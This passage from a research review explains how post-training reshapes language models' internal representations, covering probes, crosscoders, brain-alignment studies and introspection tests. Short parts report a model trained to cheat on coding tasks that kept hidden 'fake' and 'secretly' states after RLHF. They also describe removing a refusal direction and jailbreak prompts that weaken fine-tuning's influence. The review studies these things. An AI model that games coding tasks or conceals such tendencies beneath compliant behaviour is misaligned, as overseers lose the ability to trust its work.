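The sensitivity is how much the prediction changes when the pixel changes slightly, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty is zero if the network ignores the stamp and positive if it still relies on it, even when its diagnosis is right. Neither an answer key nor a simple preference between two diagnoses can penalize a right diagnosis for relying on the stamp.

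The correction identifies only what the network should ignore. Once it stops relying on the stamp, the network might start using the lungs, or it might find another shortcut, such as how the hospital positions its patients. The network may also still represent the stamp, so a probe might be able to tell which hospital an image came from even if that information no longer affects the diagnosis. In that case, the human marks have changed how the network uses what it represents, which makes it more reliable at other hospitals.

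Marking regions doesn't help if the right and wrong features occupy the same pixels. If a network sorts objects by colour when it should sort them by shape, a person can't mark the colour without also marking the object. A follow-up, *Right for the Right Concept* (2020), therefore had people correct the concepts a model used, so they could tell it to ignore colour. The closest equivalent for a language model is probably a written critique or a mark on a faulty step, but neither directly constrains the internal states behind the answer.

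### Prediction and feedback in an artificial language

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training more directly in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*. They trained small models on Brocanto2, an artificial language for describing moves in a board game. It has 13 words, including nouns such as "pleck" and "neep", and a few strict rules. For instance, adjectives follow the noun and agree with it in gender, and the verb comes after the object.

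The models had two layers and about 15 million parameters, and each started from random weights. A prediction model learned to predict the next token in grammatical sentences. A feedback model learned to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using the correct verdict for each one. A combined model learned both tasks at once. All of them learned well. The prediction model wrote new grammatical sentences 91% of the time, and the feedback model judged every test sentence correctly.

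Yang and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis to compare how the models grouped the same phrases and sentences:

| Models compared | Correlation in layer 1 | Correlation in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and feedback | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Prediction and combined | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Feedback and combined | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The prediction and feedback models therefore had almost unrelated representations, and the combined model was more like the feedback model. When the researchers retrained each model from ten different sets of random weights, runs with the same kind of training had correlations of 0.70 or more with each other, so random differences between runs don't explain these results.

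This shows that corrective feedback can have a large effect on how a network represents language. However, the prediction model was trained only on grammatical sentences, while the feedback model was also trained on ungrammatical ones, so some of the gap may come from this difference in training data.

RLHF is also unlikely to change a chatbot this much, because it starts from a pretrained model and usually includes a KL penalty. The Brocanto2 models had no earlier representations to preserve. Even the combined model learned both tasks together, whereas a chatbot learns prediction first.

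A different representation isn't necessarily a better one. A model trained only to judge grammar could group all the correct sentences together, regardless of which game move they describe. It would get a perfect score but might represent less of what the sentences mean than a model trained on prediction.

### What the human learners' brains resembled

The same study followed 102 adults as they learned Brocanto2 over seven days. They heard a phrase or sentence, saw the game piece or move it described, judged whether the wording was grammatical, and then saw a tick or a cross. Nobody explained the rules. The researchers scanned the learners' brains on the first day and compared the activity patterns with the models' representations.

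Although the learners were corrected after every answer, the prediction model explained the most unique variance in their brain activity, meaning variance that the other models could not explain. Its match was also more reliable, reaching statistical significance in all ten retrained versions, compared with four out of ten for the feedback model.

Yang and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct judgments. Of their models, this one is the closest to RLHF. It averaged about 96% accuracy, but none of its ten versions significantly matched the brain data. A model can therefore learn the task well without representing the sentences as people do. A model trained with both rewards and prediction did match the brain data, so the result is not evidence that rewards prevent a match in a model that has also learned to predict text.

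The feedback model was more useful for a different task, helping to predict which learners would do well later. The researchers built a separate model for each learner and used it to predict how that learner would judge 144 new items on the seventh day. Predictions based only on learners' early answers had a correlation of 0.27 with their actual scores. Adding first-day brain activity from regions that matched the feedback model raised the correlation to 0.43, increasing the variance explained from about 7% to 18%. Adding brain activity linked to the prediction model brought no significant improvement.

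This second finding is less secure. The advantage of the feedback-linked activity over the prediction-linked activity was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). In a simpler analysis, tested on learners it had not been fitted to, the two kinds of brain activity predicted scores almost equally well, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.26. The finding is also about differences between people. It suggests that some learners' brains responded to the sentences in a way that helped them generalise, but it doesn't show that feedback would make a language model generalise better.

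Brocanto2 feedback was also much more informative than most ratings of a chatbot. If an answer to a yes-or-no question is marked wrong, the other answer must be right. But when a rater rejects a chatbot's explanation of the Moon's phases, the rating shows only that some other explanation would have been better.

### Do tuned language models resemble the brain more?

Researchers have made similar comparisons with full-sized language models, mostly to study people. They give a model the same text that people read or heard in a brain scanner, fit a linear regression from the model's activations to the brain activity, and test how well the regression predicts brain activity they left out of the fit. A higher correlation between predicted and actual activity means a better match.

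Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, compared eight base models with 17 versions tuned to follow instructions. Tuning improved the match with human brain activity by 6.2% on average. They also fine-tuned one base model on the same answers with and without the instructions. Both versions improved, but the one trained with the instructions improved more. Tuning generally did not improve the match with human reading times.

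Nearly all these models had learned by imitating example answers, so the average is almost no evidence about the effect of human feedback. Only one, StableVicuna-13B, had gone through RLHF. Its base model, LLaMA-13B, had an average correlation of 0.220 with the brain data. This rose to 0.229 after the model learned to imitate conversations, then fell to 0.225 after RLHF. Such small differences in a single model can't show whether human feedback helped or harmed the match.

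The 6.2% gain may be partly an artefact. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, examined studies that held back random samples of brain activity for testing. In one of the datasets, people read short passages one sentence at a time, so a held-back sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used to fit the regression. Brain activity recorded a few seconds apart is similar partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A model can therefore appear to predict brain activity just by treating neighbouring sentences as similar.

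To show how serious this is, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that represented only which samples were close together in time, with no information about language. It roughly matched or beat the language model GPT-2 XL on three datasets when random samples were held back. On the passage dataset, it accounted for over 80% of the variance in brain activity that GPT-2 XL explained. When the researchers held back whole passages instead, its score fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed well above zero, so some of the match between language models and brains is real.

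Hadidi and colleagues name Aw and colleagues' work among the studies that used random samples, but the problem doesn't seem to affect all of it. For one dataset, in which people read a chapter of *Harry Potter*, Aw and colleagues kept the scanning runs separate. Tuning improved the match there by 3.8%, the smallest gain of the three datasets, so the improvement from tuning may be real but smaller than the headline figure.

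Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, also found no benefit from tuning in a large comparison. They used brain scans and eye-tracking data from 50 people reading five science articles. To predict these data, they used each model's attention weights, which measure how much it draws on each earlier word as it processes a new one, rather than its activations. Larger models better predicted both brain activity and the points at which readers looked back to earlier words, but base and tuned models of the same size did equally well.

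Gao, Ma and colleagues got the same result with people listening to a Chinese audiobook and with Llama 3, whose tuned versions Meta had trained partly on human preferences. When the listeners answered questions about the story, the base version of the 8-billion-parameter model predicted brain activity slightly better than the tuned version (0.219 versus 0.211), but at 70 billion parameters the tuned version did better (0.259 versus 0.243). The researchers note that tuning might show a clearer benefit if people in the scanner were following instructions, but they had no suitable data to test this.

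*Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024), by contrast, used representational similarity analysis and found that models trained to follow human values and preferences matched brain activity better than their base versions, and that this training mattered more than size. The two studies measured different parts of the models with different methods, which may explain some of the disagreement. Until someone applies both methods to the same models and brain data, there is no good reason to believe that human feedback consistently makes language models more brain-like.

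Even a consistent improvement might reveal little about comprehension. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) found that the brain's language network is best modelled by the formal side of language, such as grammar, rather than the functional side, which includes reasoning and world knowledge. A model could therefore match that network well without understanding why the Moon has phases. Aw and colleagues found that models with more world knowledge matched the brain better, but larger models also tend to know more, and size correlated even more strongly with the match.

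Experiments that directly change how well a model's representations match brain activity are more informative than correlations. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict brain activity less well. In a test with BERT, a small language model, the match fell significantly for six participants, but the model's ability to predict text did not change significantly. Brain-like representations are evidently not necessary for predicting text, though comprehension may depend on them in ways that this task doesn't measure.

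Comparing models with other parts of the brain might better test whether human evaluation improves comprehension beyond pattern-matching. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) tests whether language models specialised in six domains each best predict activity in the brain regions associated with their own domain. Nobody has yet used this approach to compare two copies of a model that differ only in whether people rated their answers.

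## What changes inside a model after post-training

Comparing the internal states of a base model with those of its post-trained version shows what training changed more directly than comparing a model with a brain. Most of these studies find that post-training keeps the base model's mechanisms and changes how strongly, or how early, they act. Evidence of new mechanisms is rarer, and the best example comes from training on preferences that probably did not come from people.

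### Reading a state and replacing it

Researchers can build a very simple probe for truth by averaging a model's activations over many true statements, doing the same for false ones, and subtracting the false average from the true one. The result is a direction that points from false to true. If activations had only two numbers, averaging (1, 4) for true statements and (−1, 4) for false ones, the direction would be (2, 0). A new statement with activations (0.8, 3) would score 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 3 = 1.6, and sigmoid(1.6) gives an 83% probability that it is true.

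A probe can be accurate without showing that the model tracks truth. "Paris" and "France" often occur together in text, so the probe may only detect familiar combinations of words. Negated statements help check this, because "Paris is not in France" has the same familiar words but is false. A more complex probe may also learn to work out whether a statement is true from other information in the activations.

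Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) had the model answer TRUE or FALSE to pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They saved the activations from the true statement, then ran the model on the false one, substituting the saved activations at one layer and one word. If this raised the probability of TRUE for the Seattle statement from 5% to 90%, the logarithm of the ratio between TRUE and FALSE would rise from −2.9 to 2.2, showing that the activations at that layer and word strongly affect the answer. Researchers can repeat this for every layer and word to map where the model handles the information.

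Researchers can patch activations between models, for example by copying a base model's activations into its post-trained version. If the post-trained model then answers correctly, it can still use what the base model represented.

### Old circuits and thin wrappers

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how models keep track of objects. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and ends with "Box F contains the". A model that guesses at random among the seven objects is right 14% of the time.

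In the base model Llama 7B, the researchers traced this ability to 72 attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Some heads find where in the list the box appears, others carry that position to the end of the prompt, and a last group uses it to look up the object. The researchers tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model by replacing the output of each of the remaining heads with its average.

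| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Same 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations shared by chatbot users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, changing all the weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size almost never produced the right answer, so Llama's original circuit remained after fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues patched activations from the fine-tuned models into that circuit, Llama also got better at the task. They conclude that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms.

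That conclusion slightly understates the change, because the original heads account for only six or seven of the 16 points that arithmetic training added. When the researchers searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones, so fine-tuning had extended the mechanism as well as strengthened it. None of these models learned from human preferences, and training on conversations hardly helped.

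Fine-tuning can also hide an ability without removing it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying abilities and usually added a thin "wrapper" on top of them. An ability that seemed lost came back after only a few steps of further training on a related task. If fine-tuning had erased it, the model should have needed much longer to relearn it. A workshop version, *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?* (2023), supported these claims with tests on language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The conclusion resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the fine-tuning used artificial tasks and no human feedback.

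### How preference training avoids toxic output

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, came closer to human feedback by using DPO to make GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B less toxic. Some neurons in these models each add a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by the neuron's activity. Some of those vectors make toxic words more likely. If DPO reduces such a neuron's activity from 2 to 0, the neuron stops contributing to the output, even though its vector is unchanged.

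The researchers found that DPO left the toxic vectors in place and made small changes elsewhere that kept the model from using them. They could also undo the effect and make the models toxic again. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, a later analysis, found that switching off toxic neurons accounts for only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity. DPO also made other neurons more active, and these pushed the output away from toxic language.

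Lee and colleagues designed their preference pairs to reduce toxicity, so the experiment shows what a preference algorithm can do, not what models learn from ordinary raters. Avoiding toxic words also requires less understanding than explaining the Moon's phases. But a model could similarly bypass the false explanation that Earth's shadow causes the phases, still representing it but rarely giving it as an answer.

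### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence

Du and colleagues made a broader comparison of base and post-trained models, mainly from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they mapped where the model handles facts before and after post-training, and the two maps had a correlation of about 0.98 or more on every dataset. That correlation is somewhat inflated because they first set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, which makes many entries match automatically. On a few datasets, the largest difference at a single point was still half of the full scale.

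Activations patched from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones. Post-training may instead have rearranged the same information into a form that the base model can't use.

The truth direction was already in the base model, and post-training changed it very little. A probe trained on the base Llama and used on Instruct, Meta's post-trained version, had an accuracy within four percentage points of that of a probe trained on Instruct itself. Adding the base model's truth direction to Instruct's activations also switched Instruct's answers between TRUE and FALSE about as well as adding Instruct's own.

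The probe trained on the base model classified statements about cities with 81% accuracy on the base model and 96% on Instruct. Post-training seems to have made these true and false statements easier to tell apart along a direction that already existed. On the other five datasets, the probe's accuracy changed by less than four percentage points. All the statements were simple, such as which country a city is in, so it is unclear whether the same direction would distinguish a good explanation of the Moon's phases from a bad one.

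Refusal changed much more. The researchers calculated a refusal direction by comparing activations for harmful and harmless requests. They removed this direction from Instruct's activations on harmful requests, added it on harmless ones, and counted the answers that began with a phrase such as "I can't".

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
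|---|---|---|
| No change to the activations | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had hardly any effect on the Instruct model. The base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, so post-training changed the internal states that control refusal rather than creating the behavior from nothing.

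These results can't separate the effects of imitation from those of human feedback. Meta trained Instruct partly on human preferences, but the supervised fine-tuned model was trained on another developer's data and is not an earlier stage of Instruct. Any difference between the two models could come from the examples they imitated.

Du and colleagues also investigated why post-training changes a model's confidence. A few neurons, called entropy neurons, make a model more or less certain without changing which word it ranks first. Base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons don't explain why post-trained models are often overconfident.

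### Features found only in the chat model

Researchers choose what a probe looks for, so it can miss changes they didn't expect. A crosscoder searches more widely by learning one large dictionary of features for both models. It approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few of these features, such as three parts "Moon" plus one part "question". It uses the same amount of each feature for both models, but gives the feature a separate vector in each. If the "Moon" vector has length 2 in both models, they both use the feature. If it has length 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, the feature seems to belong only to the chat model.

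Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, express this on a scale from 0 for base-only to 1 for chat-only:

½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / larger length)

Researchers have also shown that vector lengths can be a badly wrong guide to which features are exclusive to one model. Standard crosscoder training penalises long vectors, so a weak feature's vector for the base model can shrink to zero even though the concept is there. The dictionary can also list the same concept twice, once for each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that standard training does nothing to make features exclusive to one model. Researchers judge exclusivity only after training, from the vector lengths.

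Minder and colleagues checked whether each supposedly chat-only feature also helped to reconstruct the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the standard method found 3,176 chat-only features, but most of them failed this check. Another training method, which limits how many features can be active instead of penalising length, produced far fewer false chat-only features.

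The genuine features responded to things like harmful requests, questions about the model's own feelings and false statements by the user. Features that respond to false statements could help a chatbot correct someone who insists that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases. However, the method can't show whether chat training created such a feature or only changed when an existing one becomes active.

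About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. To see how much these tokens matter, the researchers fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model's later layers and measured how far the resulting word probabilities were from the chat model's usual ones. Restoring the chat model's own activations at the template tokens alone brought the probabilities at least as close to the usual ones as adding the half of the chat-only features most specific to chat.

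The difference between the two models was also over three times larger in the first nine tokens of a reply than over the whole reply. Much of what chat training changed therefore seems to be how the model begins an answer. But restoring the template tokens did not remove the whole difference, and the crosscoder also missed much of what the chat model does later in an answer.

### How much fine-tuning contributes to one answer

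Crosscoders describe changes over a large collection of texts. TuCo, short for tuning contribution, measures the effect of fine-tuning on a single prompt. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, rely on the fact that each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. At every layer, they feed the fine-tuned model's current total into that layer of both models. The base layer's output counts as the pretraining part, and the difference between the two layers' outputs counts as the fine-tuning part. They add up each part over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt, and calculate

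TuCo = size of fine-tuning part / (size of pretraining part + size of fine-tuning part)

If the sizes are 10 and 90, TuCo is 0.1. If one layer makes a change and a later layer exactly reverses it, that change adds nothing to the result.

As expected, chats had a higher TuCo than ordinary web text. For eight of the nine models, a random chat scored higher than a random web excerpt at least 89% of the time. TuCo fell when a prompt used tricks to get past a model's safety training, and it was generally lower still when the trick worked. Fine-tuning seems to have less influence in those cases, which fits the idea that it is a thin wrapper over abilities the model already had.

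Nuti and colleagues also multiplied the fine-tuning part by factors from 0.75 to 1.25. In Llama 2 13B, a 25% increase raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. On a benchmark of 57 academic subjects, average accuracy improved by 1.0% to 2.7%, depending on the model, even when the researchers chose the best factor for each subject. The best factor could be above or below one, so these gains don't show that more fine-tuning means more knowledge.

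TuCo measures the amount of change but not the kind, so a friendlier opening and a better explanation of the Moon's phases could both score high.

### What a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method, the Jacobian lens, for finding internal states that a model can put into words. The lens calculates how a tiny change in the activations would affect the chance of each word appearing next or later in the text. Averaging over 1,000 prompts shows which words a given state generally makes more likely. For instance, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five, the lens shows "halfway" and "done", though neither word is in the prompt or the answer.

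The researchers applied the lens to a post-trained model and its base model. In one prompt, a user says they took Tylenol and the pain is gone. When the dose was 1,000 mg, which is normal, the post-trained model's states at that point corresponded to words such as "safe" and "maximum". When it was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model's states corresponded to "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

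The two models then gave similar answers, so the base model probably also had the information it needed about the drug. The clearest difference is when each model represents its reaction. In related tests, the base model tended to do so only once its own reply began, while the post-trained model did so as it read the user's message. One plausible reason is that a base model uses its activations during the user's message to predict the user's next words, which an assistant doesn't need to do. The earlier reaction could improve comprehension if it affects how the model interprets the rest of the message, but these comparisons don't test that.

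Post-training also changed what the lens showed about the model's own behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues asked the base and post-trained models to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden subject appeared in nearly every trial with both models, but words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of the post-trained model's trials and 17% of the base model's. "Damn" appeared in 82% and 30%, respectively. Neither appeared when the models were told to think about the subject. The researchers acknowledge that these words may be a response to the instruction itself, rather than a sign that the post-trained model notices its failure.

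In another test, the post-trained model had to continue from a choice it would not normally make, such as favouring cheap food over animal welfare. The lens strongly showed the word "BUT", so the model represented a conflict, yet it still argued for the imposed choice 88% of the time.

Most of these comparisons cover post-training as a whole, but one follows a model through separate stages, ending with safety training by RLHF. Earlier training had taught this model to cheat on coding tasks, and the lens showed words like "fake" and "secretly" even on ordinary coding requests. After RLHF, the model behaved well in chat-style tests, but those words still appeared, though less often, which suggests that some of the earlier states remained, as with toxicity.

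Gurnee and colleagues also showed that training what a model says can change its other behaviour. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it to imitate a good reflection. It then behaved better on tasks without interruptions. The lens showed words such as "honest" and "ethical" during those tasks, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the corresponding states. The model was trained to imitate model-written text, not on human ratings, but the result is good evidence that training on what a model says can affect states it uses elsewhere.

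### An ability that appears after preference training

The strongest case for a new ability comes from tests of whether a model can detect interference with its own activations. Researchers calculate a vector for a concept such as "bread", add it to the activations in a middle layer, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so it is unsurprising if the model names it. Saying whether anything was injected is harder, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection with answering "yes" to that question.

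*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether several open models could detect concepts injected into them. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected concept about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In the study's main setting, the post-trained version detected about 39% of injected concepts and never reported one when there was none.

To find out which training was responsible, the researchers used the published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B and trained their own versions. The table shows how much more often each version reported a thought when one was present than when none was, and how often it both detected and named the concept.

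| Training | Detections minus false alarms | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Published supervised fine-tuned model | −11.5 points | 1.7% |
| The same model, imitating preferred answers | −13.5 points | 4.6% |
| The same model, trained with DPO | +14.4 points | 7.0% |
| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 points | 3.6% |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 points | 1.0% |
| Base model trained directly with DPO | +8.4 points | 2.4% |

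The model improved only when it learned from the difference between preferred and rejected answers. Imitating the preferred answers didn't help. For this training, 5,000 pairs were enough, and they didn't have to cover any particular subject. A better answer format can't easily explain the improvement, because the supervised fine-tuned model could already answer questions and still did worse than chance. Even after it improved, the model was poor at naming what it had detected.

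The preferences probably didn't come from people, since no human chose the preferred answers for the closely related Olmo 3. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from comparisons that it can't learn from imitation, but it doesn't show what human judgment adds.

A more mundane explanation is that adding almost any vector makes a model more likely to say "yes". An earlier study of another model found that injection also shifted its answer to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" toward "yes". The researchers tested whether a single direction that promotes "yes" could explain their results. If it did, a vector and its opposite couldn't both trigger detection. But in 23.3% of pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often, both the difference between the two concepts' vectors and the opposite of that difference triggered detection.

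The researchers then traced the mechanism in Gemma. Certain features, which they call gates, make the model answer "No" by default when asked whether it detects an injected thought. Gates are most active when nothing has been injected. Many earlier features respond to different kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates, which allows the model to say "Yes". When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into runs without an injection, the model falsely reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

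This circuit works much less clearly in the base model, which the researchers take as evidence that post-training built the gates. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey interprets his own results with Claude models more cautiously. Versions trained to avoid refusals did better at such tasks, which suggests to him that kinds of post-training differ in how well they bring out an underlying ability.

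Some of the results for Gemma fit Lindsey's interpretation. Removing the refusal direction from the post-trained model and using weaker injections raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single vector, trained on other concepts, raised detection by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. The post-trained model could therefore detect far more than it normally reported, but these results don't show that the base model could too.

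Other apparent self-knowledge may have a much simpler cause. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned a small model to begin its answers to certain prompts with randomly chosen words. The model could then answer questions about what its first word would be, though it had not been trained on such questions. But the test allowed only those words as answers, so the model may just have repeated the word it associated with the prompt. Detecting an injected concept is better evidence of access to an internal state, because the written question is the same with or without an injection.

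### Telling a new mechanism from a stronger old one

If an ability appears only after post-training, the base model may have lacked the information, the means of using it, or both. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by joining the earlier layers of either the base or the post-trained model to the later layers of the other.

| Earlier layers | Later layers | Likely explanation if the combination succeeds |
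|---|---|---|
| Base | Post-trained | The base model had the information, and post-training changed how the model uses it |
| Post-trained | Base | Post-training improved the information, and the base model could already use it |

If neither combination works, post-training may have changed both halves, or the two models may represent the same information in incompatible ways. Researchers could check for the second possibility by fitting a simple translation between the models' activations on unrelated text and trying the combinations again.

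Researchers can also test how little it takes to produce the ability in the base model. If a better prompt, one added vector or a few training steps are enough, most of the mechanism was probably already there. This test needs a control, because a few training steps can also teach a simple task from scratch. Researchers could give the same training to a model known to lack the ability and see whether it learns as quickly.

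In Gemma's base model, the gates respond weakly to injected concepts. To test what post-training changes, researchers could multiply that response until it is as strong as in the post-trained model. If the base model then detects injections without false alarms, post-training mainly strengthened something that was already there. If it still can't tell when a concept has been injected, post-training must have added something else that the mechanism needs.

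## How post-training changes the use of what a model represents

A model can represent the answer to a question and still answer incorrectly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured this gap in six base models and their post-trained versions, all with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The study compared what probes could decode from the models' activations with what the models answered. Post-training made the models worse at one judgment and fixed another, though the base models already represented the information needed for both.

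### Separating ability from bias

In the main task, a model read a German text and judged whether a person or an AI had written it. The correct answer was known, and the evidence was in the text, so the model didn't have to recall a fact.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model may strongly favour one answer. Psychologists handle this problem with signal detection theory, which measures a judge's sensitivity as

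d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of AI texts that the judge calls AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that it calls AI. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5, and 31% becomes about −0.5. A judge with a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31% has a d′ of 0.5 − (−0.5), or about 1.0.

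If the same judge becomes more willing to answer "AI", it might call 93% of AI texts and 69% of human texts AI. The z-values are 1.5 and 0.5, so d′ is still 1.0. A judge who can't tell the texts apart has equal rates and a d′ of zero, however biased it is. d′ falls below zero only if the judge calls human texts AI more often than it calls AI texts AI, which a general preference for one answer can't cause.

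Many of the models gave the same answer to almost every text, so Laubrock calculated d′ from how much higher each model scored the word for "AI" than the word for "human". A d′ of 1 means that a random AI text gets a higher AI score than a random human text 76% of the time, and a d′ of −1 means 24% of the time. Bias adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change their order. A model with a negative d′ may still answer "human" every time, but the features of human texts raise its AI score.

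Some gaps between what a probe can read from a model and what the model answers come from bias alone. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a small Qwen3 model could tell if 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe scored a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" was stronger for the valid conclusion 89% of the time, so most of the information had reached the output, but the threshold for answering yes was too low. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%.

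### Worse at recognising AI text

Laubrock used 300 short chat messages, 103 passages from a local newspaper and 238 textbook summaries. Students wrote the human chat messages, and current AI models wrote counterparts on the same topics. Probes separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper passages and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' answers separated them much less well. The table shows the d′ of each base model's answers, then that of its post-trained version with the same prompt.

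| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

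Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Across three wordings of the prompt, the average fall was 0.29, but only eight of the 18 combinations of model and text type got worse with all three wordings. Post-training therefore tends to weaken this judgment, but not reliably in any given case.

The information that the models failed to use was fairly shallow, consisting of ordinary signs of style. A classifier that only counted words did as well as the probes or better. Those signs also differ between kinds of text. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper passages and applied them to the chats in three of the model families, the probes ranked the chats the wrong way round, with a median d′ of about −0.5. A model can therefore get a d′ below zero by applying one rule to every kind of text.

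Most of the post-trained models seem to have treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read sentences in the chats as signs of AI writing, but the students in this collection used more long words and adjectives than the AI models did. This may be because the post-trained models learned an outdated picture of AI writing as stiff and formal, though the data can't confirm it.

Labelled examples in the prompt partly corrected the mistake, and using 16 of them raised sensitivity in most conditions tested. But the post-trained model remained worse than its base model in all five direct comparisons. On the chats, for instance, Gemma 3 4B reached 0.48 before post-training and −0.27 after.

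Post-training also changed how the models used a hint about the answer. If a prompt says that 80% of the texts are by AI instead of 20%, an ideal judge should raise the log-odds of "AI" for every text by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77

The base models raised them by only 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models raised them by 3.67 to 10.93, and the increase varied between texts. These increases were larger partly because post-trained models generally give more extreme probabilities. The change was smaller and less consistent when measured against the spread of each model's scores.

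Larger models may fail differently. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages as AI, respectively. Yet Claude's confidence ratings ranked a random AI message above a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. Its failure looks more like the misplaced threshold in the logic test than the smaller models' reversed judgments.

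### Better at understanding "not"

Other researchers can't check the authorship results directly, because Laubrock can't share the texts. He therefore ran a similar test on 748 public pairs of negated statements. Bokaro is a city in India, for example, so "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true. Probes ordered every pair correctly in all six base models, which gives the maximum d′ of 4.54, and stayed at or near that level after post-training. The answers changed much more:

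| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

(The figures for the Gemma base models are less certain, because those models gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".)

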